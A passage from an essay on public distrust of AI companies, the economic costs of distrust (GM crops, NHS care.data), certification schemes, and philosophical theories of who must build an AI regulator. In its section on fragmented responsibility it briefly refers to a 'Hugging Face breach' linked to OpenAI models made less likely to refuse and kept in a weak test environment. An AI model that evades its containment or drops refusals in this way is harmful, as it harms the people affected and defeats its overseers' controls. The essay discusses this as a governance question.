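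None of this measures public opinion. Trent (2026) argued in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* that people who have a bad experience with one product conclude that "AI does this" and hold it against the whole technology. That is plausible, but the available polls don't test it, and the best-timed one suggests the opposite.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September. In the poll of 1 to 5 October, the figures were 46% and 45%. Both polls came after the Hugging Face breach and before Anthropic's October report, so the improvement doesn't show how either event affected opinion. The question was also about AI in general. To detect a spillover, a pollster would need to ask about another company, such as Anthropic or Google, before and after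 OpenAI's disclosure.

Mulgan's fourth premise is therefore plausible for AI but unproven. Theory gives good reasons to expect a spillover, and the chemical industry had one, but these polls can't show whether the incidents of 2026 made people trust the other developers less.

### How much people trust AI companies and governments

Surveys can measure distrust even when they don't show what causes it. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about companies and the government in the same survey. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the wording, and *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the overall results. Pew Research Center (2026) also asked how the growing use of AI made people feel, in a survey with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The most recent figure, from *Few Americans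 have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026), concerns technology companies more broadly.

| Date and sample | What Pew asked American adults about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 people | Confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% had not too much or none |
| Same survey | Confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% had not too much or none |
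| 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 people | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both | 9% more excited, 52% more concerned, 37% equally both |
| November 2026 | Confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% had confidence, fewer than for any other group Pew asked about |

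At least 26% of Americans must lack confidence in both the companies and the government, since 59% and 67% add up to 126%. The two figures don't show that people would rather leave AI to the companies, because Pew asked about two different jobs. Many people evidently doubt that the government will regulate AI well but still want it to try. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a national poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which majorities across party lines said the government had not done enough to regulate AI.

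Wording makes a large difference to such results. Pew found in June that only 9% of people were more excited than concerned, while Navigator found 46% favourable in October. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, so fewer report a positive view. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, whereas the two sides were almost level in Navigator's October poll.

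Britons are not much keener on the AI giants. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five said they weren't fans.

### Would better governance change this?

People may distrust AI companies for reasons that have little to do with their governance. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI has a good reason to dislike the companies that build it, even if they test their models carefully. Others may dislike all large technology companies. Pew's question about tech leaders doesn't separate the heads of AI developers from those who run social networks or online shops.

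The timing supports this objection. Half of Americans were already more concerned than excited in June 2025, and the 52% who said so a year later answered before the Hugging Face breach became public. The incidents of July and October therefore didn't cause most of that concern.

But fear of the technology can't be the whole explanation. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI itself, and a general fear of losing work to machines wouldn't obviously produce that gap. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Those industries have had dedicated laws and regulators for years, so having a regulator clearly doesn't make an industry popular. The regulators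 may not be at fault, because people who think a product is harmful are right to stay wary of a company that sells it legally.

A single survey also can't show what would happen if governance improved. Distrust of AI companies may lead people to want more regulation, or a general suspicion of powerful organisations may explain both. Researchers could learn more by showing a random half of a sample the news about OpenAI's models, then asking everyone how much they trust Google and Anthropic. If the half that read the news trusted them less, the news must have caused the difference. Researchers could then add a sentence saying an independent inspector had checked both companies, and see whether trust recovered.

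The most awkward survey result for Mulgan is that two thirds of Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. A new regulator may inherit the government's poor reputation, much as newcomers do in Tirole's model. But the pattern by party suggests that some of this doubt is about whoever is in office. Pew found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability while a Republican was president. In Navigator's October poll, a majority disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, and many people were unsure which party to trust on it or trusted neither.

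A body that outlasts governments and keeps some distance from them might escape part of that distrust, and it could be useful even before people trusted it. If it made careless companies more careful, the public would be safer even if polls never showed more trust. That would satisfy O'Neill, who puts trustworthiness first, but the economic benefits Mulgan expected would come only if people also noticed the change and acted on it.

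## What lost trust costs the economy

Distrust of AI companies damages the economy only if it changes what people do. Someone who tells a pollster that they distrust a chatbot's maker but keeps using the chatbot has cost the economy nothing. Mulgan's economic argument holds only if a failure makes people distrust a technology and that distrust leads them to refuse it or press for restrictions. The refusal or restrictions must then slow the technology down or keep it out of some uses, and those uses must be worth more than whatever people do instead.

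| Link in the chain | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Failure leads to distrust | Opinion before and after the failure, preferably compared with people who never heard about it |
| Distrust leads to refusal or restriction | Signs that people refused, or officials acted, because of distrust rather than price or lack of interest |
| Refusal or restriction leads to slower or narrower use | A comparison with a similar place or group that carried on |
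| Less use leads to lost benefit | The value of the blocked use, minus the value of what people did instead and any harm they avoided |

In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined people's data to look for benefit fraud, because it violated their right to private life. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Tony Blair Institute, 2025) used SyRI to illustrate how people may turn away from public services they don't trust. But stopping an unlawful system is a gain, so a tally of the costs of distrust should leave it out.

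Mulgan relied on two cases, GM crops and personal health data.

### GM crops in Britain and Europe

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was labelled as GM, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well. In the same year, after long insisting that beef was safe, the government admitted that infected beef had probably given people a fatal brain disease. A scare over GM food followed in early 1999, and the supermarkets withdrew the purée. Shoppers who had bought the labelled purée for three years and then avoided it had probably changed their minds about the risk.

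Governments restricted GM crops as well. The EU effectively stopped approving new ones between 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let each member country ban their cultivation, which more than half did. Nábrádi and Popp's *Economics of GM Crop Cultivation* reported that by mid-2009 other countries had approved or nearly approved over 40 GM crops that the EU had not. Companies hadn't applied for EU approval for some of these, perhaps because they saw little point.

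Britain tried to settle the question in 2003 with a science review, a public debate called "GM Nation?" and an economic study by the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, which Mulgan then ran. The debate drew about 37,000 feedback forms, most hostile, although participants were more strongly opposed than the general public. The economic study found that existing GM crops might save farmers some money and trouble. But any benefit to the country was "likely to be limited, at least in the short-term", according to the environment secretary's summary in Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament. The trade publication Just Food quoted two of the study's reasons, that few of the crops suited British conditions and that weak consumer demand would probably limit take-up.

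Only the weak demand could be a result of distrust. BakeryandSnacks' *UK government still uncertain on GM Crops* (2003) reported that, in the study's view, longer-term costs and benefits would depend on public attitudes and on the ability to regulate. Mulgan later made a similar argument about AI. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize with conditions, and its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it unprofitable.

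The estimates for Europe are larger. In *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops*, Park, McFarlane and colleagues (2011) calculated that EU farmers' margins would rise by between €443 million and €929 million a year if they grew GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever it made agronomic sense. They noted that farmers grew GM crops on only about 0.1 million of the EU's 102 million arable hectares in 2009. The forgone margin comes to roughly €1 to €2 a year for each person in the EU. The estimate covers only farmers, so it doesn't subtract the benefit to shoppers who were glad to avoid GM food.

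ISAAA's *Review Says GM Crop Ban in Europe Is Counterproductive* cites an earlier review that estimated the potential gain from GM crops at between €0.1 million and €42 million a year for individual member states. Some countries evidently gave up almost nothing, and ISAAA had no reason to choose a low figure, since it promotes GM crops.

Britain did have an institution, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which began work in 2000, advised ministers on ethics as well as science, and recommended the public debate. But it could only advise, it started after the supermarkets had given up on GM food, and it closed in 2005. Parker, Acland and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying the Science and Technology Dimensions of Emerging Public Policy Issues*, thought that earlier and more inclusive public engagement might have made the debate more constructive.

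An earlier commission with more power might therefore have helped. But apart from the cheap purée, the first GM crops mostly benefited farmers and offered shoppers very little. If a product does nothing for you, even a slight doubt about its safety is a good reason not to buy it. I think GM crops are weak support for Mulgan, since distrust did restrict them but the measured losses were modest and some of the rejection was reasonable.

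### care.data

NHS England's care.data programme is a better test of the harm distrust can do, because few people disputed that it would be useful. NHS England planned to copy patients' records every month from general practices (family doctors) into a central database for planning and research. A 2012 law required practices to hand over the records unless a patient opted out. In January 2014 the NHS sent leaflets to 26.5 million households. The leaflets had no opt-out form and, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, didn't directly mention care.data. Ford, Kazempour and colleagues (2020), in *Media content analysis of general practitioners' reactions to care.data*, cite a survey of 1,400 people in which only 23% remembered receiving a leaflet.

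NHS England suspended care.data in February 2014, within weeks of launching the campaign. It closed the scheme in July 2016 after a review by the National Data Guardian, according to NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*. The Register (2016) found that NHS England had spent £7.7 million on the scheme since April 2013, excluding other bodies' costs. *Care.data has been scrapped, but your health data could still be shared*, published by The Conversation, reports that the central database never received any GP records under the scheme.

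By May 2016, 2.2% of patients in England, or about 1 in 45, had told the NHS's central data body not to share information that identified them. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016) also counted 1,461,877 uses of a separate opt-out that kept records inside the practice, though this may count some patients twice. So the great majority of patients had not opted out, yet researchers got nobody's records. (Many patients had never heard of the scheme, so their silence wasn't consent.)

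The opt-outs alone would have done much less damage than suspending the scheme, which removed everyone's records at once. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, imagined a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in a rare cancer. If 5% of the adults opted out at random, the chance would fall to 78%, and if 20% did, it would fall to 71%. A study can also become biased if people with a particular illness are more likely to opt out.

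Ford and colleagues found that GPs recognised the scheme's value for research but distrusted its safeguards and the government's likely uses of the data. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, argued that the scheme had legal authority but lacked social legitimacy. The leaflet explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, and didn't make clear who would get the data. Economic growth was one of the scheme's official aims, which probably made it harder to present the scheme purely as a public good.

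A public institution with the legal power to collect the records already existed, but it turned out not to deserve much trust. HSJ, a health service journal, reported that the data body admitted it had failed to act on about 700,000 opt-outs because it lacked the "resources or processes". The case supports Mulgan's claim that a lack of trust can stop a useful project, but it also shows that public authority isn't enough to prevent this.

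The government tried again in May 2021 with a similar scheme. Tazare and colleagues counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs in one month, which raised the share of patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. The scheme was still on hold in July 2023, according to a later update to Understanding Patient Data (2021).

### What research lost

*Uniting the UK's Health Data* (Sudlow, 2024), a review for the government, found that researchers could use England's national GP data only to study COVID-19, not cancer, diabetes or dementia. Sudlow wrote that barriers to health data delayed or prevented hundreds of studies. Hospital records can't replace GP data because, as UK Biobank pointed out, GPs see and manage almost all cases of some conditions, including arthritis, dementia and asthma.

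Distrust doesn't explain all of this. UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers had given permission for it to follow their health through their records, but in 2024 UK Biobank was still waiting for access to their GP data, so patients' refusals can't have been the reason. Sudlow put much of the blame on the number of organisations that control health data and interpret the law differently. Nobody seems to have reliably estimated the value of the lost research in pounds, or how much of that loss distrust caused.

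The cost of replacing care.data is at least visible. Eight years after it closed, Sudlow called a central system for GP data England's "highest data priority", according to Pulse's *Sharing of GP data is of 'highest priority', says Government-commissioned review*. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, have since promised £600 million for a Health Data Research Service (HDRS), according to Imperial College London's *Building the Future of UK Health Data*. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million in December 2026 for eleven projects that will use NHS data.

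### Why people do and don't use AI

The best British evidence on AI comes from the Tony Blair Institute's 2025 survey with the pollster Ipsos, which covered 3,727 adults. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* explains that it recruited people from random addresses and gave tablets to those who were offline, so the survey didn't miss the people least likely to use AI. They gave these barriers to using generative AI:

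| Barrier | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Lack of trust in AI content | 38% |
| Privacy and data security | 32% |
| Ethical concerns | 28% |
| Cost | 15% |
| Lack of access to tools | 3% |

The top answer concerns what the tools produce, so it supports Mulgan less strongly than it appears to. Someone who worries that a chatbot invents facts needs a more accurate chatbot, and a commission could help only by making chatbots more accurate or showing people which ones are. Privacy is closer to what a regulator can protect. Younger people were more likely than older people to cite a lack of trust, although they were more positive about AI overall. They may know its faults better because they use it more.

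People who use AI more tend to trust it more. Among working adults, 56% of those who hadn't used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it weekly at work. The Tony Blair Institute found that regular users were still more optimistic after it controlled for age, income, education and other differences. It acknowledged that the relationship was "potentially circular", since people who like AI may use it more, and people who use it may come to like it. Researchers could test whether use builds trust by giving free tools and training to a random group of non-users, then comparing their trust with that of the other non-users. To test whether trust leads to use, as Mulgan suggests, they would have to change how much people trust a tool, perhaps through a credible inspection, and see whether more of them used it.

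Margetts and Mökander reported that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in public institutions to regulate it. This is closer to Mulgan's claim, but again it is unclear which causes the other. More than 70% of British adults told the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, but feeling more comfortable might not make them use it more. Information campaigns may not increase use either. *Public engagement with UK government data science* (Rempel, Barnett and Durrant, 2018) reviewed 49 articles on new technologies and warned against assuming that information leads to acceptance.

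There is less evidence about companies, and it goes out of date quickly. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses in 2023 and 2024 why they weren't using AI, the most common answer was that it didn't apply to their work. Better regulation won't persuade a company to buy AI if it sees no use for it.

### AI has spread without much trust

More than a billion people now use AI and investment in it is booming, although most people in repeated surveys say they don't trust the companies behind it. If distrust were greatly slowing AI's growth, the effect should be visible by now. In Britain, more than half of adults had used generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release.

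An essay for Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that a technology produces growth only when the public trusts it enough to adopt it deeply. It proposes a public AI corporation modelled on the BBC, which helped bring radio into British homes from 1922. But by the essay's own account, radio had already become "an overnight commercial success" in the United States, which had no such broadcaster.

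Mulgan's defenders could reply that the losses from distrust fall in particular fields. The Tony Blair Institute distinguishes AI that people choose to use, such as a chatbot, from AI that others use on them, such as a system that decides who gets benefits. People who distrust a chatbot can avoid it while everyone else carries on, but they can't individually avoid a system that a hospital or a government runs. They have to object to the whole system, and a fairly small number of objectors may be enough to stop it, which is roughly what happened to care.data. Mulgan's defenders could also argue that people would use AI even more if they trusted it. That may be true, but it's a weaker reply because it would be hard to refute whatever happened.

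People's views of AI vary a great deal with its use. In the institute's survey, 40% were comfortable with AI that personalises training at work, but only 17% with AI that monitors workers. Some uses in health are also less sensitive than others. In 2022, 54% of British respondents found it acceptable for AI to diagnose minor health problems. The difficulty may lie more in who controls the records than in medicine itself.

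In 2025 NHS England paused work on Foresight, an AI model trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people, after doctors' leaders objected to its use of GP data that the NHS had collected for COVID-19 research. Distrust held up AI in a sensitive field, but the size of the loss depends on whether the model would have worked. medConfidential, which campaigns for patient confidentiality, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that there is no evidence for the success claimed for a flagship model trained on patient records. More government control wouldn't necessarily calm such disputes. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026), Ali, a trainee GP, worried about a proposal to move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians.

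### What a trusted body would have to achieve

Suppose an AI system that reads patient records would be worth £1 billion a year, and distrust might block it for five years. A benefit next year is worth a little less than the same benefit today, and the British government usually discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year. The loss from the block is then

£1bn × (1/1.035 + 1/1.035² + 1/1.035³ + 1/1.035⁴ + 1/1.035⁵) ≈ £4.5bn

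A public body that costs £50 million a year would cost about £226 million over the same period, or 5% of £4.5 billion. It would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the block by 5 percentage points, for example from 30% to 25%.

Now suppose the body also takes three months to review the system. That costs another £250 million in lost benefits, for a total of about £476 million, and the body has to lower the chance of a block by between 10 and 11 points. The same calculation for less and more valuable uses gives:

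| Value of the use per year | Reduction needed without delay | Reduction needed with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 50 points | 55 to 56 points |
| £1 billion | 5 points | 10 to 11 points |
| £10 billion | 0.5 points | 6 points |

For a very valuable use, the body's speed matters a lot and its budget hardly at all. For a minor use, the body is worth having only if it can spread its cost over many uses. These figures exclude the benefit of any accidents the body prevents, and they assume that the AI system itself is worth having.

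Neither of Mulgan's cases shows that a public body would achieve the five points. Britain had an advisory commission on GM crops and a data body with legal powers, but distrust still blocked or delayed the technology. The calculation gives a commission's supporters a target, but they still need evidence that a better-designed commission would reach it.

### The cost of competing certificates

Private assurance schemes could try to earn the public's trust instead, by testing AI products and certifying the good ones. But if several schemes compete, buyers have to work out what each certificate means. If 10,000 hospitals, councils and companies each spent £2,000 of staff time a year on understanding each scheme, the total would be £80 million a year with four schemes and £20 million with one. The extra £60 million is more than the budget of the public body in the example above.

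Sellers may also have to pay for several audits and pass the cost on to buyers, as they may when American states enact conflicting laws. A careless seller can look for the easiest scheme, and if buyers can't tell the schemes apart, every certificate loses value.

Health research has had a similar problem for years. Carter and colleagues describe complaints from 2006 about overlapping approval bodies with sometimes conflicting standards, which made NHS organisations reluctant to share data even where the law allowed it. In 2024, Sudlow found that access to NHS England's data still often took many months or even years.

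Competition between schemes also has advantages, since a single scheme could impose a poor test on everyone or charge too much for it. Buyers could keep most of these advantages if the schemes agreed on a common minimum standard and reported their results in the same format. All four schemes could stay in business, and a hospital would have to learn to read only one kind of certificate.

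## Who is responsible when nobody has been given the task

Five strangers on a beach see a swimmer struggling in a strong current. There is no lifeguard, nobody is in charge, and a safe rescue would take three of them working together. If all five do nothing and the swimmer drowns, something has clearly gone wrong. But each can truthfully say that they couldn't have saved the swimmer alone.

AI governance has a similar gap. Many people inside and outside AI companies want a body that can set rules for every developer, but nobody has been given the job of creating one.

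The word "responsible" has several meanings. Someone on a jet ski who knocked the swimmer into the current would be responsible in the sense of being to blame for the danger. A lifeguard would be responsible for attempting a rescue because that is part of the job. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about, and people can have it without having caused the danger or holding any post. Before anyone has acted, it is the only kind the five strangers could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) lists as an open question whether, and on what basis, people must create a group that can act when none exists.

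A court can decide whether OpenAI is to blame for the Hugging Face breach, and the board committees in the White House accord have duties that come with their role. Neither kind of responsibility obliges anyone to build a regulator. Legislators come closest to having that duty because their job is to make laws, but that job doesn't determine which institutions they should create or who must act if they don't.

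### Forming a group that can act

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people, with no leader and no agreed way to make decisions, can sometimes be morally responsible for failing to act. If several train passengers watch an attack that they could easily stop together, most of us would blame them for doing nothing.

Held treated cases differently when the right action isn't obvious. If three strangers find a man under a collapsed building and can't agree how to free him, they may not be responsible for failing to use the right method, but they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose one. People who disagree about how to regulate AI are in much the same position, so their disagreement is a reason to build a body that can settle it.

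According to Held, if a random collection of people is responsible, every member is responsible to some degree. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, gave the counterexample of a passenger who calls the police and begs the others to help, while they all avoid eye contact. The passengers failed to act as a group, but it would be absurd to blame the one who tried. A developer that worked hard for binding rules and didn't get them would have a similar defence against blame for the lack of rules, though not against blame for its own conduct.

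Schmid also thought that a failure belongs to a group only if its members are jointly aware of what they should do together. Anyone who thinks the others haven't noticed the danger should therefore start by getting their attention, which an open letter can do. Since *Pacing the Frontier*, no leading developer can plausibly claim to be unaware that its rivals' staff are worried too.

*Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson 2007) mentions an objection from Stanley Bates, who noticed that the groups in Held's examples all have at least an informal way of deciding what to do, so Held's conclusion may not extend to people who have none. This is a serious problem for holding a billion AI users responsible as a group, but it hardly matters for the leading developers, which are few and already meet in an industry forum.

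Stephanie Collins reached a similar duty without holding the unorganised group responsible at all. The argument of Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, applied to the beach, runs as follows:

1. Only a moral agent can have a duty to act, and a group is an agent only if it has enough structure.
2. The five strangers have no such structure, so there is no group agent to have a duty to save the swimmer.
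3. Nobody has a duty to do something they are unable to do, and no stranger can perform the rescue alone.
4. But each stranger can take steps towards forming a group that could perform it, and may have a duty to take them.
5. If the group forms, it then has the duty to save the swimmer.

She called the individual duty in step 4 a collectivisation duty. It can be strong even for someone who has no duty to swim out alone. Suppose you are one of the five, and each of the other four has an independent 10% chance of following if you silently start swimming. The rescue needs at least two of them to follow, and the chance of that is about 5%. Shouting instructions first takes almost no effort, and if it raises each person's chance of joining to 50%, the chance that at least two join rises to about 69%.

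The duty to build an institution therefore comes before any duty of the institution itself. A commission that doesn't exist can't neglect its work, so the complaint that nobody governs frontier AI must be about the people who could help create one. Their duties change once it exists. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Stephanie Collins's *Group Duties*, each member's duty in an organised group depends on how the group makes decisions and on that member's role in it. In a group organised to rescue someone from drowning, a poor swimmer might only have to call the emergency services. A safety researcher who ought to campaign for a regulator today might later have to do little more than answer its questions honestly.

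According to Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Collins's argument applies only where no existing group is able to act. This makes it hard to apply to AI, because national governments already exist and can regulate the developers within their borders. Kahn's own version drops this condition. She argued that people who contribute to a harm arising from many uncoordinated actions should help create, maintain or reform a body that can prevent it, since otherwise they will go on contributing. On her version, the existence of Congress doesn't excuse a developer from this duty.

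### Many hands

When many people contributed to the lack of an institution, it is hard to identify who is to blame and give them the job of building one, though that would be simpler. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

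The lack of an AI regulator came about in a similar way. Companies competed, legislators waited, officials preferred voluntary schemes, and customers bought the products anyway. Nobody's contribution seems large enough to make them answerable for the whole result.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no one is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the Hugging Face breach looks fragmented. Different people at OpenAI may be responsible for making the models less likely to refuse, for the weaknesses in the test environment and for the handling of earlier warnings, even if none of them is to blame for the whole breach.

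In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) also addresses a common excuse, "If I don't do it, someone else will." If this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and then no one is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been about to do the same thing.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan came close to this excuse when he defended the withdrawal of the company's safety guarantee, but he was addressing whether holding back would help. A company can be responsible for its part in a race and still be right that it can't end the race by stopping alone, so the duty to help form a group matters.

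Thompson proposed making specific people responsible for an organisation's design. They would watch for structural faults and recommend changes, and if they failed, everyone would know whom to blame. He wanted these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admitted that the two can conflict, because much of the best knowledge comes from working inside the organisation and having friends there. He also saw the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands.

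Blame still has a use in this approach. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals and attributed much of the disaster to a "failure of imagination". Thompson thought this weakened its recommendations, because nobody can sensibly redesign an office without knowing what the person in it decided and what else they could have done. An inquiry into an AI accident should therefore find out who made which decisions, even if its purpose isn't to punish anyone.

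But someone has to create the overseers' posts. Where no organisation has the authority to do that, Thompson's remedy does not specify who should start.

### Grounds for choosing who must act

The political philosopher David Miller tried to explain how to choose who should be responsible. Brooks quotes his view that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue if someone could relieve it, so we must always hold somebody responsible for relieving it. He looked for connections between the problem and the people who might fix it, including causing the problem, being at fault for it, benefiting from it, being able to put it right, and belonging to the same community as those who suffer.

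Dzah adds a sixth, outcome responsibility, from Miller's 2007 book. Collins (2016), in *Distributing states' duties*, defines this as having a result credited or debited to one's agency, perhaps without deserving blame. An example would be a developer whose model injures someone despite every reasonable precaution. For AI, outcome responsibility overlaps heavily with causing the problem, so the table uses only the first five.

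The problem here is that companies are building frontier AI while no institution is able to govern them all.

| Candidate | Causes the problem | Is at fault | Benefits | Is able to act | Shares a community with those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Most directly, by building the models and racing | For particular failures, such as weak containment | Most | Know most, but can't bind their rivals | Partly, since their models affect people far beyond their home countries |
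| National governments | Partly, by encouraging the race or leaving it unregulated | Where they knew of a danger and ignored it | Through growth, taxes and military power | Can compel companies within their reach | Most strongly, with their own citizens |
| International bodies | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Can convene and advise, but need states to give them power | With everyone, but loosely |
| Researchers | Partly, by making models more capable | Where they hide dangers | Through pay and careers | Can test models, warn people and refuse work | As citizens and members of a profession |
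| Customers | Slightly, by paying for it | Rarely | By using the products | Large buyers can set conditions, while individuals can mostly vote and complain | As fellow citizens |

The grounds for responsibility conflict. Developers do most to cause the problem, gain most from it and know most about it, but governments are the only candidates here that can compel a company to act. Miller's theory has no formula for such conflicts, and counting the grounds that apply to each candidate wouldn't settle this one, because someone who can't pass a law has no duty to pass it, however much they have caused or gained.

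Governments and developers should probably divide the task. Governments have to supply the legal power, and developers can supply information and money. Collins argued in 2016 that the costs of a state's duties can reasonably be distributed according to where those duties come from. On that approach, if a government has to regulate partly because AI companies create risks and profit from them, it can fairly charge those companies for the regulator. A levy set by law would be better than donations, which a company could threaten to withdraw.

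Basing responsibility on the ability to act also has a complication. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, explains Miller's objection that this approach confuses how effective someone would be with how much they would have to sacrifice. For example, the strongest swimmer on the beach might be recovering from surgery. In AI, the leading developer could do a lot to slow frontier development, but it would give up a lot by doing so alone. It would give up much less under a law that also bound its rivals. So the developer may not have to stop by itself, yet still have a strong duty to help bring about such a law.

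Miller's grounds also supply a reason missing from Mulgan and Leppänen's case for foundations and civil society. A foundation that has money, knows how to design institutions and has no AI product to sell can help with the design without much sacrifice, so it has a duty to do so.

### Sharing responsibility more widely

The idea of a shared community raises the question of who belongs to it. A Kenyan or a Peruvian may face the same risks from an American model as an American does, but cannot vote in American elections. Miller argued that obligations of justice, as distinct from basic human rights, apply mainly between people who live in the same nation state. The political theorist Iris Marion Young rejected this limit in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), arguing that such obligations come from the ways people's actions affect each other, and that political institutions are a means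 of meeting them.

Young's main example was clothing. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, through chains of importers, exporters and subcontractors. She said factory owners who broke labour laws deserved punishment, but many worked on thin margins and claimed that a competitor would undercut them if they treated workers better. If activists got one factory closed, two more were likely to open elsewhere.

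Young concluded that everyone who helps keep an unjust system running shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, including people who have done nothing blameworthy. They can meet it only by organising with others, often through the state. Even the workers share it, because they have the strongest interest in change and know things that outsiders don't. She said that people with more power over the system have more responsibility.

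For AI, this would include chipmakers, investors, cloud providers and customers as well as developers. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot isn't to blame for the race between AI developers, but the subscription helps pay for it. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* develops Young's view into a responsibility to take part in global civil society. For most customers, that might mean supporting a campaign or asking a candidate about AI policy, which most could do without giving up the product.

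Thompson warned that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything, and that warning applies here. Young admitted in 2005 that she still had to explain how to divide the responsibility. She later suggested looking at people's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together. Those criteria still mostly pick out governments and developers, so her view adds people who should help but doesn't greatly change who should lead.

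The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised another objection in her foreword to Young's last book. She saw no reason to spare people blame if they have a duty to act and let the time for it pass. That seems right, and it strengthens the duty. A legislator who has just taken office may not be to blame for the lack of an AI regulator, but will be after ignoring the problem for five years.

Young was also writing about injustice that was already happening to particular workers, whereas much of the danger from frontier AI lies in the future, and people disagree about how large it is. A risk can still create a duty, as when a builder must fence off a deep hole. But people who doubt the risk will also doubt the duty, and Young's theory can't settle how large the risk is.

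### Whether governments hold the duty by default

Onora O'Neill distinguished primary from secondary agents of justice. A primary agent can decide who must do what, and can give other people and organizations the powers they need. A secondary agent contributes mainly by meeting the demands primary agents place on it, such as obeying the law. States are usually primary agents, and companies are usually secondary ones. On this view, governments have the duty to build an institution for AI because they can assign everyone else's duties.

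Kahn gives three practical reasons for the same conclusion. A government can divide up tasks and costs more efficiently and fairly than an informal norm can. More people will comply with its rules, because some respect its authority, others fear its penalties, and everyone is more confident that the rest will comply. It can also choose one rule where several would work, so that people don't each follow a different one or give up on all of them.

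But O'Neill didn't think it was enough to name the state. *Agents of Justice* (O'Neill, 2001) stressed what others can contribute when states are weak, and *Global justice* (O'Neill, 2004) warned against assuming that states can secure people's rights if they lack the power to do so. Governments can fail to govern AI in several ways, and who must act depends on how they fail.

A government may be able to act but unwilling, as the US Congress seems to have been so far with frontier AI. An unwilling government still has its duty, just as a lifeguard who decides not to watch the swimmers is still responsible for them. But its unwillingness changes what other people should do.

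Björnsson (2019), in *Collective Obligations and Collective Responsibility*, describes a beach where several children are in danger and the adults can save them all only by working together. If the other adults are unwilling, one adult has no obligation to save all the children, because she can't. She might still have an obligation to try quickly to recruit the others before turning to her own child. By the same reasoning, a company or an American state that can't govern all frontier AI by itself should first try to bring in those who could, and then do what it can alone.

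A government may also lack the competence to regulate AI, as many Americans suspect theirs does. A rich government has a duty to acquire that competence, because it can hire experts and pay them properly. A small, poor country may never be able to test frontier models itself. Its duty might be to join other countries in a shared body, and richer governments might owe it their test results.

The hardest case is a government that is itself in the AI race. Young described poor countries that competed for investment by exempting special export zones from taxes and regulation. Governments that want their own AI companies to win have a similar reason not to restrict them, and much more money and military power is at stake.

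Thompson's account of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill shows how conflicting tasks can weaken a regulator. An explosion on a BP-operated rig killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. The agency that regulated drilling also had to promote it, and had granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations. Some of its officials were corrupt, but Thompson thought promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without corruption. The government later split the agency into three parts to separate the two tasks.

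A government could likewise keep its AI regulator apart from the ministry that promotes its AI industry. That would help with ordinary conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't stop a president who wants to beat a rival country from overruling the regulator.

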